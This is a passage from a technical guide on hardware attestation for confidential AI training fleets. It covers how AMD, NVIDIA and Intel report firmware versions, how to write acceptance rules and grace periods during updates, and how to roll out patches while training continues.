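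A match shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA published for those two versions, but not that the versions are recent. The verifier chooses the manifests based on the versions the GPU reports, so it compares an old driver with an old manifest. Unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that manifest or revoked its certificate, a GPU with a two-year-old driver can still pass.

An operator who wants to enforce a minimum version has to read the version fields as well as the overall result. The results also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled, and a rule should check both. Some checks have different names in older verifier software. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's results format reports the version match as a separate item, while version 2.0 includes it in the signature check. A rule written for the newer format may therefore depend on a field that the older one lacks.

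NVSwitches produce their own evidence, which a verifier also compares with reference values. A network card can prove its firmware version only if it has its own root of trust.

### What the evidence leaves out

AMD's report doesn't give versions for the BIOS, the hypervisor, the host's device drivers or external devices such as network cards. Powell's slides list all of these as untrusted, since SEV-SNP is meant to protect the guest even if they are malicious. That limit is sensible for protecting secrets, but an operator who wants to approve whole combinations of firmware can't use the processor's report to confirm the BIOS or management controller version. Unless those parts have their own roots of trust, as some do in Google's machines, the operator has to rely on an ordinary inventory, which a compromised server could falsify.

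Evidence also contains very little information about the past. Suppose a server ran flawed firmware throughout October, and the operator patched it and restarted the guest on 1 November. A report from 2 November gives the new version in every field, and it would look the same if someone had used the flaw to copy model weights in October.

The launch fields give no information about the time before the current guest started. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the documentation for a tool that verifies AMD evidence, treats the launch value as the lowest TCB version on which the guest ever ran. This is true unless the firmware version goes down while the guest is running, which is unusual. If a guest starts while version 24 is provisional and the hypervisor then returns to version 23, the launch value stays at 24 even though the guest has since run on 23.

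An operator who wants a history has to save each report, along with the random number that the verifier sent and the time. Daily reports would still give no direct evidence about the hours between them. More frequent reports would narrow the gaps, and AMD lets the host request a report about a guest without involving the guest. But in these reports the firmware puts zeros where the guest would have placed the verifier's random number, so the verifier can't tell whether a report is new. Such reports may be useful for taking inventory but not for releasing keys.

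All of this assumes that a server can't fake its version. In work made public in May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that a server with an AMD Milan processor could forge evidence that it had been updated. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first part of their work as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on later firmware. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply to the rest, which said that an internal expert did not think any action was necessary because the attack depends on the older flaw.

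AMD's answer is reasonable for an operator who controls the servers and knows which firmware they run. It is much less helpful to a model owner who has sent weights to someone else's data centre, because the owner relies on attestation to check that the firmware is new enough. Shen and Qin demonstrated the problem only on Milan. An owner who doesn't trust the operator would do well to keep the most sensitive weights off Milan servers, or to ask for assurance that doesn't depend on the server's own report.

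## Writing an acceptance rule for a mixed fleet

After reading a server's versions, the verifier applies the acceptance rule to accept or reject the server. An operator can write this rule in five main ways, each with a different weakness when a fleet is partway through an update.

| Type of rule | What it admits | What it wrongly refuses | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of exact hashes | Servers running a listed file | Servers with a newer release, even a security fix, until someone adds its hash | The rule's owner, at every release |
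| Minimum SVN | Every release at or above the minimum, tested or not | An older release whose flaw doesn't matter to this job | The vendor raises the counter, and the rule's owner raises the minimum |
| List of tested bundles | Servers running a whole combination that someone has tested | Healthy servers on a combination that nobody has tested yet | The operator, who has to run the tests |
| Any release signed by the maker | Every genuine release, including old ones with known flaws | Software that the operator built or altered | The vendor |
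| Support label | Every release that the vendor currently marks as supported | A release that has lost its label but still suits the job | The vendor |

Exact hashes suit the job container because every server in a job should run the same one. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the conditions a customer can put in a policy, including a requirement for a particular container hash. Companies that pool their data can use this condition to agree on the one program that may read the data. A policy can instead accept any container signed with a chosen key. This avoids editing the rule for every build, but whoever holds the key can approve new code without anyone else's agreement.

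Hashes are harder to maintain for firmware, because the expected value can depend on the virtual machine's size as well as the release. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes launch endorsements, which are signed files of expected measurements for the firmware that starts a protected virtual machine. On AMD hosts, each release has a different measurement for each number of virtual processors, while on Intel hosts the measurement varies with the amount of memory. A customer who maintained these hashes by hand would need a new set for every release.

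Launch endorsements make it practical to accept any release that Google has signed. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to Google's root certificate and that the machine's measurement is in the signed file. The rule keeps working when a virtual machine resets and starts running firmware that Google has upgraded. Each endorsement also contains an SVN, so a customer can reject old releases by setting a minimum SVN.

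Google also keeps one measurement register, PCR 0, constant across these upgrades. A rule based on PCR 0 won't refuse a machine after an upgrade, but it can't distinguish old firmware from new.

Tested bundles take the most work, partly because many parties supply the pieces. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists who is responsible for each part of a confidential deployment. The server maker or integrator and the platform operator share responsibility for the BIOS, GPU firmware and host kernel. The operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software share responsibility for the layer that schedules containers.

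A bundle can also allow more versions than it appears to. NVIDIA's configuration template specifies an exact guest kernel, 6.18.5, but lists the GPU management software as "v26.3.1+". The plus sign allows later releases that nobody has tested with that kernel.

### Five servers under four rules

Suppose an operator is updating a fleet from firmware 2.4 to 2.5 and from GPU driver 10 to 11. Firmware 2.5 fixes a security flaw and raises the SVN from 6 to 7. The operator has tested two bundles, firmware 2.4 with driver 10 and firmware 2.5 with driver 11. The vendor has since released firmware 2.6, which also has SVN 7.

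The operator considers four rules. The first checks firmware and drivers against separate hash lists, with firmware 2.4 and 2.5 on one and drivers 10 and 11 on the other. The second requires a firmware SVN of at least 7. The third accepts only the tested bundles, and the fourth accepts anything with a valid signature from its maker.

| Server | Firmware (SVN) | Driver | Separate hash lists | Minimum SVN | Tested bundles | Maker's signature |
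|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, waiting for its update | 2.4 (6) | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, fully updated | 2.5 (7) | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, half updated | 2.5 (7) | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D, a spare with newer firmware | 2.6 (7) | 11 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| E, back from repair with old firmware | 2.3 (6) | 10 | No | No | No | Yes |

Only server B passes all four rules. The signature rule is too weak by itself, since it admits server E, which has a known flaw. The minimum SVN rule correctly identifies A and E as unpatched, but on the first day of the rollout it would refuse nearly the whole fleet. The bundle rule refuses D, which may well be healthy. The operator can fix that by testing firmware 2.6 with driver 11 and adding the pair to the list.

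These rules work better together:

```
accept the server if
    every signature leads back to the right maker
    and the container has the approved hash
    and every SVN is at or above its minimum
    and the whole set of versions is a tested bundle
```

During the rollout, the operator can leave the minimum firmware SVN at 6, which admits both A and B. Raising it to 7 at the end excludes A, even if someone forgets to delete the old bundle from the list. The bundle condition mainly keeps the job running, while the other three conditions protect the model weights. A model owner could therefore enforce those three and let the operator maintain the bundles.

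### The cross-product fault

Server C passes the separate hash lists because each of its versions is on a list, although nobody has tested them together. This is the cross-product fault. If $V_i$ is the list of approved versions for component $i$, separate lists for $n$ components admit the set

$$V_1 \times V_2 \times \cdots \times V_n$$

This set contains every combination that takes one version from each list. Two firmware versions and two drivers give four combinations, but the operator in the example has tested only two of them. With six components, each with two versions, the set contains the 64 states counted earlier.

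The fault arises easily because vendors publish reference values one component at a time. NVIDIA's public service for these values has a separate file for each release of a GPU driver, VBIOS, switch firmware or network card firmware, according to an IETF wiki page. A match for every part therefore doesn't show that the versions work together.

An operator can prevent the fault by tying the values to one another. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a file format, CoRIM, for this kind of data. The current version, draft 12, dates from 1 November 2026, and the IETF working group is taking final comments on it.

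A basic reference entry in CoRIM covers one component, and a component with two acceptable releases needs two entries. The verifier compares each entry separately, so two firmware entries and two driver entries admit all four combinations. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that these entries alone can't generally describe a complex device. A single entry containing both releases' hashes, made with the same algorithm, would match no server because the draft requires that comparison to fail.

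A conditional endorsement in CoRIM works like an if-then statement that can check several components together. If the components match their expected values, the verifier adds a new claim to its record of the server. In the draft's example, a fictional manufacturer lists two acceptable hashes for a piece of firmware, but a certifier has evaluated only one of them. The verifier adds the certificate number only to its records of devices with the evaluated hash.

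An operator could record tested bundles in the same way, although the draft doesn't give this use:

```
if firmware is 2.4 and driver is 10, add the claim "tested bundle 1"
if firmware is 2.5 and driver is 11, add the claim "tested bundle 2"
```

accept the server only if it has a "tested bundle" claim
```

The first two lines would go in a CoRIM file and the last in the acceptance rule. The last line is essential because, when a server matches neither condition, the verifier adds no claim but doesn't refuse the server. The verifier also records who signed each claim, so a model owner could accept only bundles that its own engineers had tested.

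CoRIM can also express a minimum SVN, but it compares ordinary version numbers only for equality. An operator who wants "driver 570 or later" has to list each accepted driver version or put the comparison in the acceptance rule. Another type of entry can attach known vulnerabilities to particular versions. The draft requires verifiers to support conditional endorsements, but support for this vulnerability entry is optional.

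For updates that involve several components, CoRIM has a tag list that makes the verifier activate several sets of reference values or none of them. The verifier rejects the list if any set is missing, so it can't approve a new driver before the values for the matching firmware arrive. Servers could still run a mix of old and new versions while the verifier accepts both sets, so the bundle conditions remain necessary.

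For now, operators will probably have to write those conditions themselves. The IETF page examines NVIDIA's file for one release of ConnectX-7 network card firmware. The file has a single reference entry with five measurements, and it doesn't tie the card's firmware to any other component. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that its network files follow draft 6, so a verifier built for draft 12 may need to convert them. For its switch trays, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value, so even a full match covers only the measurements for which NVIDIA published values.

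### Accepting two versions during a rollout

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) gives a simple pattern for changing a rule during an update. The consortium is an industry group that promotes computing in hardware-protected memory. In this pattern, the operator adds the new version's reference values to the rule before updating the first machine. The verifier then accepts both versions during the rollout. If the rollout succeeds, the operator removes the old version from the rule. If it fails, the operator returns the machines to the old version and removes the new one from the rule.

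This would have saved the 200 servers with the new BIOS in the earlier example. The order also matters in a rollback, because an operator who removes the new values too early locks out every server that hasn't yet gone back to the old version.

The Confidential Computing Consortium wrote the pattern for workloads, meaning the code and configuration that run inside protected memory. The pattern needs several changes to work for firmware. A workload's developer can calculate the new hash before release, but a fleet operator depends on several vendors for reference values, so the operator should check that all those values are available before scheduling the rollout.

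A server can also stop partway through a firmware update, whereas a container is either the old version or the new one. So the rule should accept the complete old bundle, the complete new bundle, and any tested intermediate combination that servers have when they rejoin the job.

Rollback may be impossible, as with bundle 1.8.0 on Hopper boards. An operator who finds a fault in such a release has to keep accepting it, take the affected boards out of service or wait for a fix, so it makes sense to try the release on a few servers first. AMD's provisional updates can be rolled back, but a rule that checks the committed version must keep the old value until the trial ends.

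Removing the old version is also less final for firmware, because spares and repaired servers can arrive with it months later. They will need an update before they can receive keys. Removal also doesn't take back keys that a server already holds, so if the old firmware has a serious flaw, the operator has to stop the servers that still run it. The operator decides separately how long to accept the old version after a fix appears (the grace period).

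### Intel's labels and sample rules

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier, reduces a server's security versions to one of six labels. Intel says the service applies a new security level as soon as Intel publishes it, while cloud providers need time to patch their fleets. A server can therefore become out of date overnight even though nothing on it has changed.

| Label | Firmware and platform software at Intel's latest level? | What the server still needs |
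|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Yes | Nothing |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Changes to the software in protected memory |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Yes | Changes to hardware settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Both kinds of change |
| OutOfDate | No | Updates |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | No | Updates and changes to hardware settings |

A rule that accepts only UpToDate rejects servers with fully patched firmware if they have any of three other labels. Another firmware update wouldn't help those servers, so the operator has to decide whether their remaining software or configuration problem matters for the job.

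Intel also provides sample rules for customers who want to accept some servers without the top label. The simplest sets a minimum date, here in plain pseudocode:

```
accept if the server's security level is dated
    15 February 2023 or later
```

The date is when Intel published the level, so a server that reached the level yesterday has the same date as one that reached it on the day it came out.

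Another sample gives each security level a lifetime of seven months:

```
current = the label is one of the four for patched firmware
in_time = the level's date plus seven months is in the future

accept if current
accept if in_time
```

In a comment in this sample, Intel says both conditions must be true. But the code has two separate acceptance statements, so a server passes if either condition holds. Intel's description of the rule has it failing when the server is out of date and its lifetime has also expired, which matches the code.

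If an operator changed the code to match the comment, out-of-date servers would get no grace period, because they could never meet the first condition. Fully patched servers would also fail if Intel went more than seven months without publishing a new level. The rule could then reject the whole fleet, with no update available to fix it.

The working version counts seven months from the date Intel published the server's current level, so the time left to patch depends on when Intel publishes the next one. Suppose a server's level is dated 1 January, so its lifetime ends on 1 August. If Intel publishes a new level on 1 March, the operator has five months to patch. If the new level appears on 1 July, the operator has one month, and if it appears on 1 September, the server fails immediately. An operator who wants the same notice for every fix can count from the new level's date instead.

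The last two samples use security advisories, Intel's numbered notices about vulnerabilities:

```
Allowed list:    accept if every advisory for the server is on the list
Disallowed list: accept if no advisory for the server is on the list
```

When a new advisory is published, the allowed list refuses affected servers until someone reviews the advisory and adds it, while the disallowed list keeps accepting them until someone decides the advisory is serious enough to add. The allowed list is safer for valuable weights, but a minor advisory could stop a training job over a weekend.

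The samples can be combined to make a more careful rule:

```
accept if current
accept if in_time and no advisory is on the disallowed list
```

This gives out-of-date servers time to patch, but the operator can end that time early for a particular flaw.

According to Intel (2025), Trust Authority by default issues a signed token even if the server fails the customer's policy. The token lists which policies matched and which did not. The key broker has to read those lists, because a broker that checks only for a valid token would release keys to a server that failed the policy. Since April 2024, customers have been able to set the PolicyMustMatch option, which withholds the token unless every specified policy matches.

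None of these samples checks the job container or the GPUs. The default policies in Intel's policy-building tool likewise check only that the protected environment is genuine and up to date. Trust Authority supports composite policies, which can examine evidence from a TDX machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU together. A bundle rule needs a composite policy, because separate policies for the processor and GPU would bring back the cross-product fault.

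### Google's support labels

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* defines three labels for the production operating system images used in Confidential Space, a service that runs one container in a protected virtual machine. The newest image has all three labels and loses them one at a time as it ages.

| Label | How long it usually lasts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LATEST | About one month | The newest image |
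| STABLE | About six months | Google supports the image and monitors it for vulnerabilities |
| USABLE | Beyond six months | The image still works, but if this is its only label, Google no longer supports it |

Google Cloud advises against requiring the LATEST image label for long workloads. If Google releases a new image while a job is running, the job's image loses that label. The machine fails attestation the next time it refreshes its token, although nothing on it has changed. A ten-week training run would almost certainly hit this problem, even if it started on the day its image came out.

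The timing is also hard to predict. In Google's sample listing of images from 2023 and 2024, the gap between consecutive images ranges from 11 to 100 days.

Google recommends requiring STABLE instead. This gives a job about six months if it starts on a new image, but less if it starts on an older one. An operator planning a three-month run should therefore check the image's age as well as its label. Until 1 April 2027, when Google will start removing the label after six months, a STABLE image may be older than that.

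Google can also remove STABLE early if it discovers a critical vulnerability. This helps security because the rule starts rejecting the flawed image without anyone having to edit the rule. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine, so extending this behavior to a large training fleet is an inference. But if 2,000 servers ran the same image under such a rule, all of them would fail at their next token refresh. To restart the job quickly, the operator would need a newer image already tested with the fleet's drivers and firmware.

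## Choosing the security baseline and the length of the grace period

On the same day, one verifier can label a server OutOfDate and another can label it UpToDate, because they may use different lists of current security versions. Intel publishes these lists as part of its collateral, the signed data that a verifier needs to evaluate evidence. The choice of list sets the security baseline, which is the oldest security level that still counts as current. Intel's hosted verifier always uses the newest list. A verifier that fetches collateral from Intel without specifying a list gets one published at least a year earlier.

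### Early and standard collateral

Each of Intel's numbered TCB recoveries produces a new list. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes two release schedules. The list is available as "early" collateral on the day Intel discloses the flaws, and it becomes the "standard" collateral twelve months later. A verifier gets the standard collateral unless it requests the early one.

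TCB recovery 21 applies only to TDX. Intel published it on 10 February 2026, along with fixes for several flaws in the TDX module. Intel rates the flaws as high severity, and one may allow an attacker to gain extra privileges (Intel, 2026). On Sapphire Rapids servers, the fixes are in version 1.5.24 of the module, while recovery 20 required only 1.5.16.

Suppose a Sapphire Rapids server still runs 1.5.16 and is otherwise fully patched. A verifier with early collateral has labelled it out of date since 10 February 2026, but one with default collateral will accept it as current until 10 February 2027, even though the flaws are public for that whole year.

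The default list can be several recoveries behind. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* gives a target of two recoveries a year, but Intel published three between May 2025 and February 2026.

| Date | Newest list | Default list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 21 | 18 |
| 1 June 2026 | 21 | 19 |
| 1 September 2026 | 21 or later | 20 |
| 1 March 2027 | 21 or later | 21 |

Even the newest list can lag behind Intel's advisories. The Recovery 21 list was still the latest on Intel's page in June 2026. On 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed further flaws in TDX module 1.5.28 and earlier, and in 2.0.16 and earlier on newer processors. Those ranges include the versions that fixed the February flaws, so a server can meet the requirements of the Recovery 21 list and still have publicly known flaws.

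Intel (2026) published another advisory the same day, on a microcode flaw in Xeon 6 processors. In it, Intel announced a further TCB recovery without giving a number or a date. Until a newer list covers the August flaws, an owner who wants to exclude servers with the old module has to check the module's SVN directly. This works only if the fixed release raised the SVN.

### Requiring a minimum evaluation number

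Every list contains a TCB evaluation data number (21 for list 21), which Intel raises at each recovery. The number belongs to the list, not the server, so it shows how recent the verifier's standard is.

A verifier needs this number because it often gets collateral from a cache that the data centre's operator runs. Intel's signature is valid on both the early list and the default one. An operator who is late with patches could supply the older list, and a verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date would not notice. An owner can prevent this with a minimum:

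```
read the evaluation number in the signed list
reject the list if the number is below the owner's minimum
otherwise, judge the server against the list
```

Intel's collateral service also lets a verifier request a list by number. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that this is for owners who want a list between the two schedules. On 1 March 2026, for example, the early list was 21 and the standard list was 18, so an owner who wanted list 20 had to request it by number. A separate query returns the most recent numbers, so the owner can tell whether a new recovery has started.

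An owner can also use the minimum to set the grace period. An owner who allowed 30 days for recovery 21 would have required at least list 20 until 12 March 2026 and at least list 21 after that.

Intel described a simpler method in 2023, in which the operator downloads new collateral but waits before loading it into the cache. This gives every workload the same grace period, normally no longer than the 30 days before the old collateral expires. It also lets whoever runs the cache set the deadline. That is fine for a company that trains on its own servers, but a model owner who doesn't trust the operator should set the minimum in its own verifier.

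A rule that ends the grace period early for particular advisories needs recent verification software. Intel's quote verification library sometimes omitted TDX module advisories from its results for recoveries 18 and 20, so such a rule could have missed a banned advisory even though the label and date were correct. Intel fixed this in version 1.24 of its attestation software in late 2025.

### Fortanix's objection and Intel's reason

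Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, an article for the security company Fortanix, says that valid lists from the two schedules were once at most six weeks apart. Intel extended the gap to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months for the November 2024 one. Beekman objects that an operator could now delay security updates for a year without the workload's owner being able to tell.

Fortanix says it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed information about the current evaluation numbers, which lets a verifier tell the lists apart. Beekman advises owners to check the number themselves or ask whether their verification provider does. Fortanix has a commercial interest, since the article promotes its own verifier as already making this check, but Intel's documents confirm the twelve-month gap.

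Intel says it made the change to give customers more choice and flexibility. It also warns that if the status changed to out of date immediately, a large percentage of a service's users could lose access before they could update. Under an older attestation system, Intel had to choose one grace period for everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one and others wanted none.

This is a good argument for publishing several lists, but a weaker one for making the oldest the default. Owners who know about the setting can choose a stricter list whatever the default is, but defaulting to the oldest gives everyone else a year-long grace period they didn't choose.

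Early collateral can contain errors, however. The early list for recovery 19 wrongly required a BIOS update on some servers where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* dates the error to mid-May 2025 and says Intel planned to correct it on 8 August. For about twelve weeks, a strict rule based on that list would have refused servers that had the necessary fix. The error affected SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, but a mistake in a TDX list would have the same effect.

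### Azure's default baseline

Cloud providers can choose an even older baseline. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* listed number 10, from November 2020, as the default for SGX attestation on Azure. Customers could select newer baselines up to number 15, from February 2023. Intel had published number 20 in August 2025, so even the strictest option was five recoveries behind.

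Microsoft explains that its default baseline may lag behind Intel's latest so that attestation doesn't fail for customers who need more time to update their platform software. Baseline 10 requires version 2.9 of that software on Linux, while baseline 15 requires 2.17. Microsoft recommends that customers install the latest version and select the newest baseline that Azure supports.

Azure's servers may have been fully patched under the old default, rather than running five-year-old firmware, but a customer who relied on the default check could not have confirmed this.

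The default may have changed since then. Microsoft's FAQ explains that an Azure caching service sets the baseline, but it doesn't give the current number. Customers can find it in the Azure portal, along with the other available baselines, and then set a newer one in their attestation policy. Those who use Azure's shared attestation service first have to create their own instance. All of this concerns SGX, and Azure may not use the same baseline for TDX.

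### When waiting is worth the risk

A short grace period limits how long attackers can use a known flaw, but it also forces operators to install a patch before anyone has much experience with it. In 2022, for example, Intel put off plans to enforce a set of microcode and software updates through attestation because the updates had caused functional problems on some products. The updates did fix the security flaws, so operators had to choose between the risk of malfunctions and the risk of attack.

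Beattie and colleagues modelled this choice in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). The risk of an attack grows while a machine stays unpatched, but the risk from a faulty patch falls as other users discover its problems, so the best time to patch is when the total expected loss is lowest. Using data on patches from that period, they estimated the best delay at 10 or 30 days.

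A simple version of the model shows how the two risks interact. Let $t$ be the delay in days, $a$ the expected loss from attack for each day of delay, and $f$ the expected loss from installing the patch immediately. If the risk of an undiscovered fault halves every week, the total expected loss is

$$L(t) = a\,t + f \cdot 2^{-t/7}$$

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of using the flaw to steal the model weights, and the owner values that loss at 200 days of the whole fleet's time. Then $a$ is 0.02 fleet-days. Suppose also the patch has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would stop the fleet for five days. Then $f$ is 0.5 fleet-days. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare delays.

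| Delay | Expected loss from attack | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Total | Total if attack is five times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 days | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 14 days | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| 28 days | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 2.83 |

The total is lowest with a delay of about nine days. If the daily risk of attack doubles, the best delay falls to about two days. Above about two and a half times the original risk, the operator should patch immediately.

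If a trial on a few servers halves the chance of a serious fault, the best delay again falls to about two days. Such trials matter for firmware that few other fleets use, because an operator can't count on someone else finding the faults first.

The model gives the best delay for one machine, but a grace period has to cover the whole fleet. If the operator waits nine days and then needs 14 days to update every server, the grace period must be at least 23 days. With a shorter one, the verifier would reject healthy servers that had not yet been updated. If every server receives the same decryption key, an attacker may need only one unpatched server, so the weights are exposed until the last server is updated. The operator can reduce this risk by updating the servers faster, without cutting the time for testing.

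### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Attackers now exploit vulnerabilities much sooner after disclosure than they did when Beattie and colleagues wrote. Checkmarx, a company that sells software security tools, puts the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now, and its researchers expect it to fall to one minute by 2028. Heaton (2026) quotes these figures in an article on a consultancy's blog, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*.

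Heaton also cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. About 31% of the breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's history. Intel's default allows more than eight times the 43-day median.

A median time to exploitation covers only the flaws that attackers did exploit, so it doesn't measure how likely they are to exploit a given flaw. Most of the exploitation figures also describe ordinary software, which is easier to obtain and test than a server's firmware.

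AI is one reason to expect attackers to exploit patched flaws sooner. It can help them compare a patch with the old code, find the flaw it fixes and write an exploit. Heaton reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack chain in three of ten cases, which no earlier model had managed. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

AI tools already help find flaws in attested firmware. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module using manual review, custom bug-finding tools and AI tools, including Gemini Pro, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. The review found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. The article doesn't list the AI tools' findings separately. Still, attackers can use similar tools, and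 they have no reason to wait for a patch before using what they find.

### What official deadlines mean for firmware

Governments have shortened their deadlines in response. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws. Agencies can fix the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet. CISA chose the short deadline partly because hackers use AI, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026).

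The directive takes the place of a system based largely on severity scores. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, lists four questions that now determine the deadline:

- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control?

Depending on the answers, an agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade. A flaw gets the three-day deadline if, for example, attackers have exploited it on systems open to the internet and can either automate the attack or gain total control. CISA has set deadlines of a few days in practice. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported such a deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

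A private training fleet doesn't have to follow these deadlines, and most flaws in attested firmware would probably not qualify for the shortest one. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32086* (2025) records CISA's assessment of a flaw that Intel addressed in recovery 20. The flaw affects some Xeon 6 processors that use SGX or TDX, and an attacker needs privileged access to the machine. CISA judged that the attack's impact would be total but that attackers could not automate it. It found no exploitation, so the flaw would probably fall outside the three-day group.

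That assessment makes sense for an ordinary network, where someone with privileged access to a server has already done most of the damage they can do. In an attested fleet, the people with that access may be the ones the model owner is trying to keep out. A data centre employee doesn't have to reach the server over the internet or automate the attack. Others are also less likely to learn of the attack, since an employee who copied protected memory would have no reason to report it. A model owner should therefore treat a flaw that needs privileged access as more urgent than CISA's criteria suggest, unless it trusts everyone with that access.

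Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar distinction in August 2026. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) says that Flashbots fixed two TDX-related flaws on all affected systems before Intel disclosed them. Flashbots waited until shortly after the disclosure to update the hosts of one service, BuilderNet, because no untrusted person had privileged access to them. This also shows that some operators can get fixes before public disclosure and so need less time afterwards.

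The right length for the grace period also depends on how an operator installs the fix. For recovery 21, the operator only has to replace the TDX module, which doesn't require a reboot if the host software supports live updates. For recovery 20, many servers needed a new BIOS from their manufacturer and a restart. After such a BIOS fix, the operator also has to register the server with Intel again and fetch a new certificate before the server can prove its new security level.

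A single grace period for every fix would therefore be too long for some and too short for others. When another company runs the servers, a week seems reasonable for a module that the operator can replace live, and a month for a BIOS update that the manufacturer has already released. These lengths are a judgement based on the risks above, since no public study measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws in attested firmware. If the manufacturer hasn't released the update yet, a deadline can't make the operator patch any sooner, and the owner has to decide whether to keep its weights on those servers in the meantime.

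## Rolling out a planned update while training continues

A grace period helps only if the operator can update every server before it ends. For a planned update, the operator usually takes a small group of servers out of the job, updates them, checks them and puts them back, while the other servers keep training. Meta calls such a group a maintenance domain.

No operator appears to have published a full procedure for an attested training fleet. The one below is inferred from NVIDIA's change-control rules, Meta's practice in its ordinary fleet and the pattern of accepting two versions during a rollout. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, and draining a server means removing its work so that it can shut down.

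| Step | What the operator does | What goes wrong if the next step comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests the new bundle, alone and alongside the old one | The verifier accepts a bundle that nobody has tested |
| 2 | Publishes the new reference values and accepts both bundles | The verifier refuses the updated servers |
| 3 | Updates a few servers and trains on them | A faulty release disables a whole domain |
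| 4 | Saves a checkpoint and drains one domain | The job crashes and loses its work since the last checkpoint |
| 5 | Installs the update and reboots | The servers pass attestation with their old firmware |
| 6 | Attests the servers again and tests them | The job tries to restart with servers that have no keys |
| 7 | Returns the servers to the job | Two domains are missing at once and the spares run out |
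| 8 | Repeats this for the remaining domains | The operator can't go back when a rare fault appears |
| 9 | Commits any provisional firmware | The verifier refuses servers that already run the new version |
| 10 | Retires the old reference values | This is the last step, and skipping it leaves a flawed version acceptable |

Steps 9 and 10 are easy to swap by mistake. If the acceptance rule checks AMD's committed version, removing the old version too early can lock out a fully updated fleet. The operator should have the servers' new AMD certificates ready before committing.

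### Testing the release and its reference values

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to confirm that a new combination is supported and to update the reference values before they release production keys. It also asks for positive and negative attestation tests when the verifier or key broker changes. Operators should run both tests on a new acceptance rule as well, checking that a server with the new bundle passes and one with an unapproved bundle fails. The negative test is needed because a rule that accepts everything would pass the positive test.

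The operator should also check where the reference values will come from. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* state that, starting with version 40.48.1000 of this network card's firmware, the values are available through NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA plans to stop including them in the firmware download. A script that looks for them there would then find nothing, and the rollout would stall at step 2.

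Updating a few servers first limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, but a small trial can't reliably reveal a rare fault. If a release breaks half of all servers, a trial on five has a 97% chance of catching it. If it breaks one server in 100, the same trial has only a 5% chance, while a trial on 40 has a 33% chance and a trial on 400 has a 98% chance. The operator should therefore start with small groups, include every server model in the trial, and watch for new faults long after the trial ends.

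The trial servers should also train together with servers on the old bundle, since the main job will contain both for most of the rollout.

### Taking a domain out of the job

Before draining a domain, the operator has to make sure the remaining servers can still reach the latest checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which manages training jobs in ByteDance's ordinary fleet. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, because each server keeps its own part and sends a copy to a peer. It chooses a peer outside the groups of servers that the sender works with most closely, since it sometimes removes a whole group at once.

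This arrangement fails if a server and its peer are in the same maintenance domain, because draining the domain makes both copies of the checkpoint unavailable. The operator can choose domains that never contain both servers, or copy the checkpoint to separate storage before draining.

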